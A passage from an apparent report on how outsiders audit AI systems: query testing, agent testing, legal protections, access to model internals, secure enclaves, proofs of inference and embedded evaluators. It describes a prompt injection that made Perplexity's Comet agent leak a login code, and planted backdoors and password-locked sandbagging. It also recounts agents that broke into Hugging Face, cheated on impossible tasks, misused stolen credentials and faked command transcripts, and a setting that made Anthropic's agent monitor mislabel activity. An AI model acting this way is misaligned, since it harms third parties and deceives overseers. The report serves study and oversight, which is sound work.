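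The nonprofit could have avoided much of the argument by sending every question through both interfaces on the same day and saving an image of the web page as well as the text. The difference in error rates would have shown how much the consumer safeguards reduced errors. Anthropic could run the same comparison itself. An API test is right for some purposes, since other companies build products on Claude that lack the safeguards of Anthropic's own chatbot, but it can't support a statement about what voters saw on Claude's website.

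The choice of interface is only one reason such tests disagree. States United found no factual errors in 402 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI in January and February 2026, although ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that the company Forum AI had found errors in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. The results differ because the two groups asked different questions, tested different products and had different scoring rules, not because chatbots became that much worse in three months.

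### Products that act

An AI agent that shops or sends email may say it placed an order when it didn't, or fail to mention one it did place. To test the agent, an examiner needs somewhere for it to act and a record of what it did.

In *WebArena*, Zhou and colleagues (2023) built working copies of several kinds of website, including a shop, a discussion forum and a site for sharing code. They gave agents 812 tasks and scored many of them by checking what had changed on the site, such as whether an order was in the shop's database. Because the sites were copies, nobody outside the experiment could receive a parcel or a message by mistake. But the copies contain fewer surprises than the open web, and the operator of a consumer agent may not let it visit a private copy.

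An uninvited examiner can instead put a page on the public web and send the agent to it. If the examiner runs the site, the site's server records every page the agent opens and every form it submits there, and the agent's operator can't edit that record. Test mailboxes and prepaid cards can show some of what the agent does elsewhere.

In 2025, researchers at the browser maker Brave used this approach to test Comet, Perplexity's rival browser, which has a built-in agent. They hid instructions in a comment on the discussion site Reddit and asked Comet to summarise the page. Following the hidden instructions, the agent looked up the user's email address, requested a one-time login code, read the code in the user's Gmail and posted the address and code as a reply on Reddit. The researchers used a test account, so no customer lost anything. Brave told Perplexity about the flaw almost four weeks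 before publishing it.

Test accounts protect the agent's user, but other people can still be harmed. An agent looking for a job can waste recruiters' time with invented applications, and one that books restaurants can take tables from real diners. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, and Hugging Face had not agreed to be the target. Examiners can lower these risks by capping an agent's spending, blocking messages to anyone outside the test, and having someone watch the agent who can stop it. But each restriction makes the environment less realistic, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

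### Terms of use and the law

Many of these methods break the rules that users accept when they open an account. Platforms commonly forbid false identities and automated data collection. AI companies also forbid attempts to get around their safeguards, and a safety test may involve such attempts.

In the United States, examiners used to worry that breaking such rules was a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who use a computer without authorisation or exceed the authorisation they have, and courts disagreed about whether terms of use set those limits. Sandvig and Karahalios, who co-wrote the 2014 classification, challenged the law in 2016 with the computer scientists Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson and a news publisher. Mislove and Wilson wanted to invent employers and jobseekers on hiring websites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated by race or gender.

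In March 2020 a federal judge in Washington ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that breaking a website's terms of use is not in itself a crime under the Act. Because the planned research was legal under this reading, the judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the Constitution protects such research. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* the next year, but left open whether a written policy alone can put part of a computer off limits.

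Neither decision stops a company from closing an examiner's account or suing for breach of contract. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy at New York University, whose browser extension let volunteers send the researchers copies of the political advertisements they saw. Midjourney, which sells an image generator, banned the artist Reid Southen after Southen used it to produce near-copies of film stills. X's terms of November 2024 set damages of $15,000 for every million posts that someone views or collects beyond a daily limit.

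European rules offer only partial help. The Digital Services Act protects only the scraping of public data, and a chatbot's replies to a test account probably don't count as public.

Examiners who fear being banned will also avoid tests that look like abuse, so the public may hear more about a chatbot's mistakes about voting than about its help with dangerous requests.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise, by a company or in law, not to punish researchers who follow certain rules. In 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute, a legal organisation at Columbia University, asked Facebook for one that would let journalists and researchers use temporary test accounts and collect data automatically if they protected users' privacy, but Facebook did not agree.

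Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed a two-part safe harbor for AI research in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. In the legal part, a company promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows rules for disclosing flaws. In the technical part, it also promises not to suspend the researchers' accounts. A company can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker when both ask for the same forbidden thing, so they suggest that universities or other independent bodies could vouch for researchers in advance. Researchers whose accounts the company has suspended would be able to appeal. More than 350 researchers, lawyers and others signed an open letter in support.

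Companies have adopted parts of this. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its protection for security research to cover research on model safety and vulnerabilities. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to waive any terms of use that forbid it. The safe harbour covers only systems the company owns or controls, so a researcher who tests an agent on someone else's website still needs that website's permission.

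Companies have objected most strongly on privacy grounds. Facebook said that the New York University extension collected data about people who had not agreed to it, and cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. Edelson and McCoy replied that those people were advertisers, whose names were already public. Two days after the ban, the Commission wrote to Facebook that the settlement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research. Privacy is a more serious concern with donated chatbot conversations, which can contain other people's secrets. An examiner who uses only invented accounts, however, collects very little such information.

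It is harder to settle who decides what counts as good faith. The open letter of 2024 criticised Meta and Anthropic for keeping that decision for themselves. A researcher who has embarrassed a company can't rely on protection that the same company may withdraw. Security programmes also tend to cover break-ins and ways around safeguards, so they may not protect someone who runs a hundred invented accounts to check whether a chatbot gives voters the right deadline.

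## When outputs are not enough: access to model internals

A health chatbot might answer every ordinary question well but recommend one company's painkiller whenever a message contains a particular seven-word phrase. Researchers call such a hidden trigger a backdoor. An examiner could send millions of questions through the API, or open a hundred test accounts, without ever typing the phrase, and the operator's logs would contain no sign of the backdoor until somebody used it. But the model's weights encode the behaviour even if nobody has triggered it, so an examiner who has them can look for it in other ways.

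Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that an audit can't be rigorous if the auditor can only send queries, and backdoors were one of their reasons. Their paper opened a debate about how much access auditors need. Later experiments support some parts of their argument better than others.

### The case against relying on queries

An AI system has too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all, so an examiner has to guess which ones matter, and failures that nobody thinks to test for stay hidden.

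Queries also test the model and its filters together. If the system refuses to explain how to make a poison, an outsider may not be able to tell whether the model or a filter blocked the answer. The difference matters if someone steals the model without its filters.

Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test can train the model to pass it without correcting the underlying fault. Queries also don't reliably explain why a model failed. Common methods change parts of the input and observe the output, but they often fail to identify what caused the decision. Asking a language model for its reasons is also unreliable, because they tend not to match the process that produced its answer. A developer who doesn't know the cause of a failure can do little except train the model on the examples it got wrong, which may not remove the cause.

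These are reasons to distrust queries, but they support a demand for deeper access only if internals, fine-tuning and development records provide what queries lack. Most of the paper therefore surveys what each can add.

### What deeper access adds

An examiner who has the weights can calculate a gradient, which shows how much a small change in each input would change the output. For the bank's applicant with one missed payment and a debt share of 50%, the gradient for debt share is 0.36, so one more percentage point of debt raises the predicted risk by about 0.36 points. An examiner who sees only output probabilities can estimate the gradient by changing one input at a time. That takes two extra queries for the bank's formula but more than 150,000 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. With the weights, the examiner can calculate the whole gradient in one pass and use it to find the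 smallest change to the photograph that makes the model fail.

Text is harder to attack with gradients because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount, though researchers have found approximations. Researchers produced some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by calculating an attack on an open model and then sending the same text to the closed ones. Examiners can use gradients to find failures that people would be unlikely to think of, and those without a closed model's weights can sometimes use an open model's instead.

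An examiner can also change the model's activations directly. A failure that requires an exact phrase in the input may need only a small change to the activations. Examiners can therefore be more confident in a model that withstands such changes than in one that has only passed a list of questions. Casper and colleagues describe this as an active area of research.

Examiners can also read activations without changing them. The paper's example is a chatbot that may flatter its users' political views. Through queries, an examiner can only collect conversations and look for flattery. With activations, the examiner can train a classifier to tell whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't adapting its answers to the user's politics. But it will rarely fail, because a capable language model almost certainly represents what a user has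 just said. If the classifier succeeds, the examiner learns only that the model has the information, not whether it uses it.

Fine-tuning, a short period of further training, lets an examiner measure abilities that a model's refusals would otherwise hide. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of that training. These measurements matter most if the developer publishes the weights, has them stolen or lets customers fine-tune the model, because other people could then change the model in the same way.

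Information about how a model was developed can help examiners decide what to test. If the people who rated a model's answers during training all came from one country, for example, an examiner might test for prejudices common in that country. Examiners can also use this information to trace a fault to its source. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked. Examiners also save time when developers share their fine-tuning settings, which may take weeks or months to find.

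Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should always report what access they had, and that deep access is necessary but not sufficient for rigour. They also warn that a weak audit can do harm by giving people unjustified trust in a system.

The paper shows that stronger techniques exist, but not that an auditor with a deadline will find more by using them. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) criticizes that paper for offering no concrete procedure and supplies one, which makes targeted changes to a language model's internals and measures how its predictions respond. The method often revealed substantial bias where an ordinary input-output test showed little. A different set of altered inputs then confirmed the risk, so an examiner could have exposed the bias through queries if they had known which ones to send.

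### Searching for planted secrets

To compare kinds of access fairly, researchers need models whose faults they already know. They can plant a secret in a model and see which examiners find it. In an early contest of this kind, teams with deeper access did better, but larger experiments have given more mixed results.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation, and one correct guess counted as success.

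With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using internals. A second AI model wrote many varied openings, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but lowered it by nearly four points on the models trained most strongly against confession.

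Part of the trouble was that the agent used its tools badly. One tool altered activations to make models more honest, but the models then reported faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Another tool correctly pointed to programming problems in a model that faked solutions to coding tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions. A more capable agent might do better with the same access. The planted behaviours may also leave clearer traces than accidental faults. Most examiners would have less scope for querying than this comparison allowed, because many commercial chat APIs don't let customers continue plain text outside the chat format.

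A model's internals can contain information that it refuses to state. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model that refused to admit it knew a user's gender, while its activations during the refusal pointed strongly to "female". The researchers chose this example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

A harder problem is sandbagging, in which a model performs below its true ability in a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute with two partners. One team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers using transcripts, prompts and probes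 that read activations.

The team classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labeling all three harmless models as sandbaggers. The probes had correctly raised suspicion about a sandbagger on many tests, but the double negatives also triggered them. After the team got 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, which is still worse than random guessing.

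Training on a single correct answer was, however, enough to restore both sandbaggers' full ability. It also improved some of the harmless models, so the team could not treat improvement as proof of sandbagging. An examiner who wants to know what a model can do may not need to know whether it was sandbagging, because the score after fine-tuning measures its ability either way. This result is the best support so far for Casper and colleagues' claim about fine-tuning, though it comes from one team and one type of planted behaviour. A model that hid its abilities for reasons of its own might be harder to unlock than one with a password.

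For small models, access to the weights may add almost nothing to what queries reveal. Liu and Yang asked GPT-6 Astra to write a formula that imitated each of two neural networks for stroke patients. Its formulas accounted for 94.7% of the variation in the networks' outputs when it could only query them, and 95.1% when it had the weights. These networks had only 25 inputs and at most two small hidden layers (groups of intermediate values between input and output). A few thousand well-chosen queries can cover much of what such a network does, but far less of what a chatbot does.

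### Trading access for queries and computing power

The most systematic comparison is still by Goyal and colleagues. They trained probes on cases with known answers and used them to carry out three audit tasks with varying access, queries and computing power. They ran every combination of these resources 64 times.

They scored two of their three tasks by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). In lie detection, this is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. If three lies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three honest replies score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the lie scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

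A lie detector with a high AUROC can still flag many honest replies as lies. A detector with an AUROC of about 0.97 might catch 90% of lies and flag 10% of honest replies. If 100 of 10,000 replies are lies, it would catch 90 of them and wrongly flag 990 honest replies.

| Task | Models examined | Gain from more access | Gain from more queries | Gain from a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the fairness gap between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
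| Detect altered answers | 1,500 small classifiers | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.7 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely any |
| Detect lies | Four large language models | First hidden layer adds 0.13 to AUROC, later ones 0.01 or less each | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | At most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

The tasks differ because the information they require is in different places. All the information needed for the fairness gap is in the outputs, so an examiner mainly needs more outputs.

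The second task resembles a case in which a bank wants to hide a refusal. When the examiner submits an applicant whom the model would refuse, the bank secretly runs the model on a similar applicant who qualifies, and reports that result, "granted". Probes given only the answer could do no better than guessing, because "granted" would be plausible for either applicant. Adding the model's raw score raised the average by 0.08, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input then added 0.05, probably because it still contained information about which applicant the model had been run on.

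In this simulation, the dishonest developer hands over the substitute model's real activations. A more careful cheat would fabricate the activations too. Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than changing one answer, because the activations from several layers have to be consistent with each other, but they didn't test it.

The third task used existing transcripts from Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. In each transcript, a user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probes received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

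With 100 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probes' average AUROC was about 0.73. Increasing the number of transcripts to 3,000 or adding one hidden layer raised it to about 0.9, and doing both raised it to 0.98. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, so an examiner who can negotiate for only one layer should ask for that one. Results differed considerably between models. With only the reply text, probes scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule about access that suits one model may be wrong for another.

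The average of 0.67 for unfamiliar lies, compared with 0.99 for familiar ones, covers several kinds of lie. In one, a model pretended not to know an answer because the user had stated a harmful purpose. In another, it contradicted its earlier description of itself. In a third, it changed its answer under pressure. On this third kind, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance, and adding hidden layers to the probes made them slightly worse.

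One likely explanation is that the probes learned to recognise the trace that an instruction to lie leaves in the activations, instead of dishonesty in general. Examiners seldom know in advance what kind of lie to expect, so in a real investigation the probes would probably perform closer to 0.67 than to 0.99.

Besides the small classifiers and artificial data, another reason for caution is that training a lie detector requires labelled examples of the model's lies, which an outsider may not have. More importantly, these experiments tested only access to activations. None of the probes used gradients, fine-tuning or the model's training data, so the results test only part of Casper and colleagues' case.

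### Levels of access

Laws and codes tend to leave the amount of access vague. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access that would give "appropriate" a definite meaning. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

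| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including the model's written reasoning, versions from earlier in training and a version without safety training; filters can be switched off | Standing instructions, available tools, sensitive topics in the training data, details of safeguards | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Output probabilities, filter responses, control over how the model picks words, fine-tuning on the examiner's data | Detailed methods of the company's own tests, tool settings | At least 20 working days |
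| AL3 | Activations, gradients, full access to filters, fine-tuning towards any objective the examiner chooses | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, rules for employees' access | More than 20 working days |

Even AL1 gives evaluators far more access than an ordinary customer has. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant gains in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the results. They think companies can clearly provide AL2. When they wrote, actual access fell well short of these recommendations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, and none had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model.

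They also state that different kinds of access don't appear to substitute for one another, which seems to contradict Goyal and colleagues. For example, a backdoor may be very hard to find through queries, even for someone who has the whole training dataset. But they accept that output probabilities can partly make up for a short deadline. If a model answers "yes" to a one-word question 1% of the time, an examiner who sees probabilities can read off the 1% after a single query, while one who sees only answers needs about 9,500 repeats to measure it to within 0.2 percentage points. Goyal and colleagues also found that no number of queries could replace access to internals for detecting altered answers. Both papers are therefore consistent with substitution working for some questions but not others.

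Many questions concern the company more than the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists 37 sources of information an auditor might use, and only seven are forms of access to the model or system itself. The others include system logs, records of computing power, board minutes, approval emails, user complaints and interviews with staff. An auditor can compare a written safety procedure with emails from the week of a release, or use records of computing power to check whether the company has trained a large model it never mentioned.

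Brundage and colleagues connect this access to the confidence an audit can justify. With API access and a few weeks, auditors can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but they have to take most of the company's statements on trust. With several months and direct evidence from inside the company, they can catch cherry-picked results, but they still can't rule out secret training runs. That would require continuous monitoring and full access, which Brundage and colleagues consider not yet feasible. They roughly estimate that the shorter audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the longer one $1 million or more.

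### Matching access to the question

Based on these findings, the table lists the least access an examiner would need to reasonably attempt each question. Some placements are matters of judgement, and better methods could change them.

| Question | Least access | What may stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the chatbot refuse people who write in a learner's English more often? | Queries | Why it does |
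| Could the model help with a cyberattack if its safeguards failed? | Queries to a version without filters or safety training | Abilities that the examiner's prompts don't bring out |
| How close was this applicant to the bank's limit? | Output probabilities | Whether the limit is reasonable |
| Is this reply a lie? | The text for some models, one hidden layer for others | Kinds of lie that the detector hasn't met |
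| Did this answer come from the input the examiner sent? | Raw scores, and preferably hidden layers | Whether the developer invented the internals |
| Is the model hiding an ability? | Fine-tuning on the task | Whether it was hiding the ability or has just learned it |
| Does the model contain a backdoor? | Weights and activations | Backdoors that current methods miss |
| Were the test questions in the training data? | Training data | How far they inflated the score |
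| Why did the bank choose a limit of 20%? | Documents and interviews | Whether staff have told the whole story |
| Has the company trained a model that it hasn't disclosed? | Records of computing power | Training on computers outside those records |

An examiner who only wants to compare refusal rates would do better to negotiate for more queries than for the weights, provided the company returns the model's real answers. If the examiner has reason to doubt that it does, even this comparison requires access deep enough to detect altered answers.

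## Giving deep access without giving away secrets

Examiners may ask for a model's activations or a company's internal reports, which the company hides from its competitors. Companies usually cite security, privacy or intellectual property when they refuse. In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) accept these concerns as legitimate but argue that they no longer justify an outright refusal, because outsiders can now get answers about a model or a dataset without seeing it. Where that doesn't work, a company can let a few people see almost everything and limit what they take away.

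### What companies and users can lose

The most obvious risk of deep access is that trade secrets will leak. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that people who work inside a company pick up unwritten know-how as well as documents, and may overhear things unrelated to their task. Remote access carries a different risk, because attackers often break into organisations with stolen passwords or keys. Someone who stole an examiner's password or key could, in the worst case, copy the model's weights or remove its safeguards. The evidence on stolen passwords and keys comes from computer security in general, not from examinations of AI companies.

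Some employees who know the same secrets can leave for a competitor straight away, whereas an examiner can agree to wait before joining one. In the United States, for example, some senior bank examiners may not take paid work from a bank they supervised for a year afterwards. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strong enough restrictions, examiners could in some respects be less of a risk than the company's own staff.

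Companies may also worry about what an examiner writes down. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report that its security consultant had prepared. Having to disclose such a report hurts a company, but it gives outsiders little reason to want fewer examinations.

Users can lose their privacy even if the company removes their names. In 2006 Netflix published film ratings from about 480,000 subscribers for a programming contest. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that knowing eight of a subscriber's ratings, and their dates to within two weeks, was enough to single out that person's record in 99% of cases, even if two of the ratings were wrong. People reveal far more in conversations with a chatbot than in film ratings.

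The academic Aleksandr Kogan collected Facebook data through a personality quiz that about 270,000 people installed. The app also collected data about their friends, and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained information on as many as 87 million people. This strongly supports vetting researchers and keeping the data on a secure server. But Kogan used an interface that Facebook offered to app developers in general, so the case is a weak argument for turning all researchers away. Many tests, such as those that use invented loan applicants, need no personal data.

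Outsiders can also copy part of a model through its outputs. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. A language model's last layer turns a list of h numbers into a score for each of tens of thousands of possible next words, so the scores can vary in only h independent directions. An outsider who collects more than h lists of scores can count these directions to find h (1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage), and then work out the layer itself, apart from a choice of coordinates. The attack used output probabilities and a setting that let customers favour particular words. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

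One layer is a small part of a model. It is easier to imitate the whole by training another model on its answers. In 2023 researchers at Stanford did this as ordinary customers, buying 52,000 answers from an OpenAI model for less than $500. Refusing an examiner a few thousand queries does little to prevent copying if any customer can buy more.

The last worry is that people will game a system once they know its rules. Suppose the bank's applicants learn that someone with one missed payment must have a debt share below 40.7%. Some might borrow from a relative to pay off a credit card just before applying, which would lower their score without making them likelier to repay. But most large American lenders use the FICO score, and the company behind it publishes the rough weight of each category, including 35% for payment history and 30% for amounts owed. Lenders still find the score useful,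 partly because the main way to improve a payment history is to pay bills on time. Gaming is a greater danger when a rule relies on facts that people can easily change. Even then, the danger is a reason to keep the rule from applicants, not from an examiner who has promised confidentiality.

Examiners also have reasons to keep their test questions secret. A developer could train its model on them, and questions about biological weapons may be dangerous if malicious people get them.

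### Sending code instead of data

The simplest technical solution is to keep the data where it is and let the examiner send a program to it. Beers and Toner describe a 2023 pilot of this approach at Dailymotion, a French video platform. The pilot was part of the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups that formed after the 2019 terrorist attacks in New Zealand. OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied the software.

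Dailymotion put its data on a secure server. The data linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the platform's algorithm recommended it. The company gave outside researchers a mock dataset so they could write and debug their program without seeing real records. The researchers wanted to test whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos, and they submitted their program with an explanation. Dailymotion reviewed the request and let the program run on the real data, and the researchers received only the result. They found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

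Because nobody outside the company saw the data, the two sides avoided a lengthy legal review. But the researchers had to trust Dailymotion to upload complete and genuine records, and the company could have rejected their question. Beers and Toner acknowledge that model owners could veto questions in every use of OpenMined's system up to then, and suggest that a law could require companies to accept important research. Without such a law, the arrangement protects the data well but does little to help an examiner whose question the company dislikes.

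### Secure hardware

The Dailymotion researchers had no test material to hide. If the examiner also has secrets, the two sides can use a secure enclave, a part of a computer that the processor encrypts and closes off even to the machine's owner. A typical test works like this:

1. The developer and the examiner agree on the test program. Each calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
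2. The enclave loads the program. The processor calculates the hash of what it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. Each side checks the signature and compares the hash with its own.
4. If they match, the developer sends the model's weights and the examiner sends the questions, both in an encrypted form that only the enclave can read.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases only what the two sides agreed to release, such as the model's score.

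The UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic tried this with OpenMined in 2024. Anthropic supplied the model and the institute supplied questions about biology. Anthropic could read the test program but not the questions, and the institute could not see the weights. Either side could block a computation. Once everything was in place, the test took less than two hours.

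This trial was only a rehearsal, because both the model and the questions were already public. The model, GPT-2, has at most 1.5 billion weights, whereas leading models have hundreds of billions or more. Beers and Toner expected that testing the largest models would take a lot of engineering but no new basic research. Google DeepMind has since described its own trial in Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*.

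Both sides still have to trust the chip. In October 2025, researchers built a device for under $1,000 that reads the traffic between a processor and its memory, and used it to extract signing keys from up-to-date Intel machines. Anyone with such a key can forge a certificate saying that a program ran in an enclave when it didn't. The attack requires physical access to the computer, so if the examiner doubts the developer's honesty, a data centre that neither side controls would be a better host for the test than the developer.

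They also have to check what the program releases. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 800 gigabytes. A score from 0 to 100% with two decimal places carries about 13 bits, far too few to contain the weights. If the program releases the model's full answers, the examiner learns much more, but the developer again risks copying. If it gives the developer a list of the questions the model got wrong, the examiner's test is no longer secret. The safest output is a single number, but it does little to help an examiner understand why the model failed.

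### Proof that a particular model answered

An enclave shows that a machine ran an approved program, provided nobody has broken into the chip. A cryptographic proof can show, without special hardware, that a particular model produced an answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes one such system, FlashProve. Users normally can't tell whether the model they asked for wrote the reply or a service in between substituted a cheaper model.

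The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights. The code doesn't reveal the weights, but the developer can't later change them and keep the same code. With each answer, the developer supplies a proof that the committed weights produced it. FlashProve uses a type of proof called a zkSNARK. The "zk" stands for "zero-knowledge", meaning the proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the claim. The proof is short enough for a user to check without rerunning the model.

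It seems odd that a short proof could cover billions of calculations. The general idea is to turn the calculations into an equation between two polynomials that holds everywhere only if every step is correct. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the developer has cheated, a check at one point, picked at random from 2^128 possibilities, will therefore miss it with a probability of at most

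d / 2^128

For a polynomial of degree one billion, that is about 3 in 10^30. Real systems add steps to hide the weights and stop the developer from choosing a convenient point.

Proofs used to be impractical for large models. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that FlashProve produced proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, at 110 tokens (words or word fragments) a second on a single H100 graphics processor. At that speed, proving 3,000 answers of 300 tokens each would take a little over two hours. That is easily practical for an audit, though proving every answer a popular chatbot gives would still be impractical. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

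A developer could instead commit to every answer and prove only those that an examiner picks afterwards. If cost rises in proportion to the overhead, proving one answer in a thousand would add 7% to 10% to the computing bill. An examiner who picked 300 answers at random would have a 95% chance of catching a developer that had used a different model for 1% of all its answers.

The examiner still has to trust the cryptography and the software that implements it. The proof also covers only the step from input to answer. A developer could use FlashProve to prove that a biased model gave a biased answer, but the proof would not show what data the model had trained on or whether managers had ignored a warning about it.

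### The case for working inside the company

Enclaves and proofs are useful when examiners can write down the whole question in advance. Often they can't do that until they have read some files and talked to the people who built the system, so an embedded evaluator works inside the company with access like an employee's.

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, argue for this arrangement. They think it can also be safer than remote access, because evaluators can work on the company's own computers in a supervised room and nobody has to send credentials over the internet. European Central Bank inspectors already work in a similar way, with read-only access to a bank's systems from a lockable office.

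Their best evidence is a pilot in March 2026, in which one person from METR, the evaluation organisation, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The evaluator found several previously unknown weaknesses. In one, changing a single setting made the system mislabel the agents' activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A copy of the system made for outsiders might not have contained the flaw.

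The investigation at OpenAI of the Hugging Face break-in was a harder case, in which three researchers had six days to examine seven agreed questions. METR had set out questions similar to six of these in an earlier post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The test had contributed, because an estimated 30% to 40% of its tasks were impossible to solve as intended, which led agents to look for ways to cheat.

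Being able to come back for more data made a large difference. On the first two visits, the researchers worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this selection was incomplete, OpenAI searched for agents that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. To check these, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, although the transcripts had gaps and showed only a little over 90% of the activity.

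Some of the transcripts were also partly false, because the agents had worked out how to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. At least 96 transcripts contained examples. The examples METR found were small, obvious trials, but METR could not rule out better-hidden ones.

The researchers could not query the main model, an internal research model that OpenAI had shut down and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. To read the transcripts, the outside researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no proof that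 the agents reading the transcripts had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

METR had also said what a thorough investigation of such an incident would require, The Decoder reported. The table compares those requirements with what the researchers got.

| What METR asked for in general | What it got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model |
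| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |

The researchers could therefore describe in detail what the agents did and the reasons the agents wrote down, but not how training had produced this behavior. OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigation is good evidence that a few outsiders can learn a lot in six days, but weaker evidence that the public can rely on such visits to find causes, since the company controlled the model, the data and the scope.

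### Pledges and terms

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all leading AI companies to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so regardless of what the others did. These evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Sam Altman made a similar commitment for OpenAI, and Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support. Companies including Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This commitment is much looser than Amodei's, because a company could meet it by giving an evaluator only API access.

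On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It lists five conditions:

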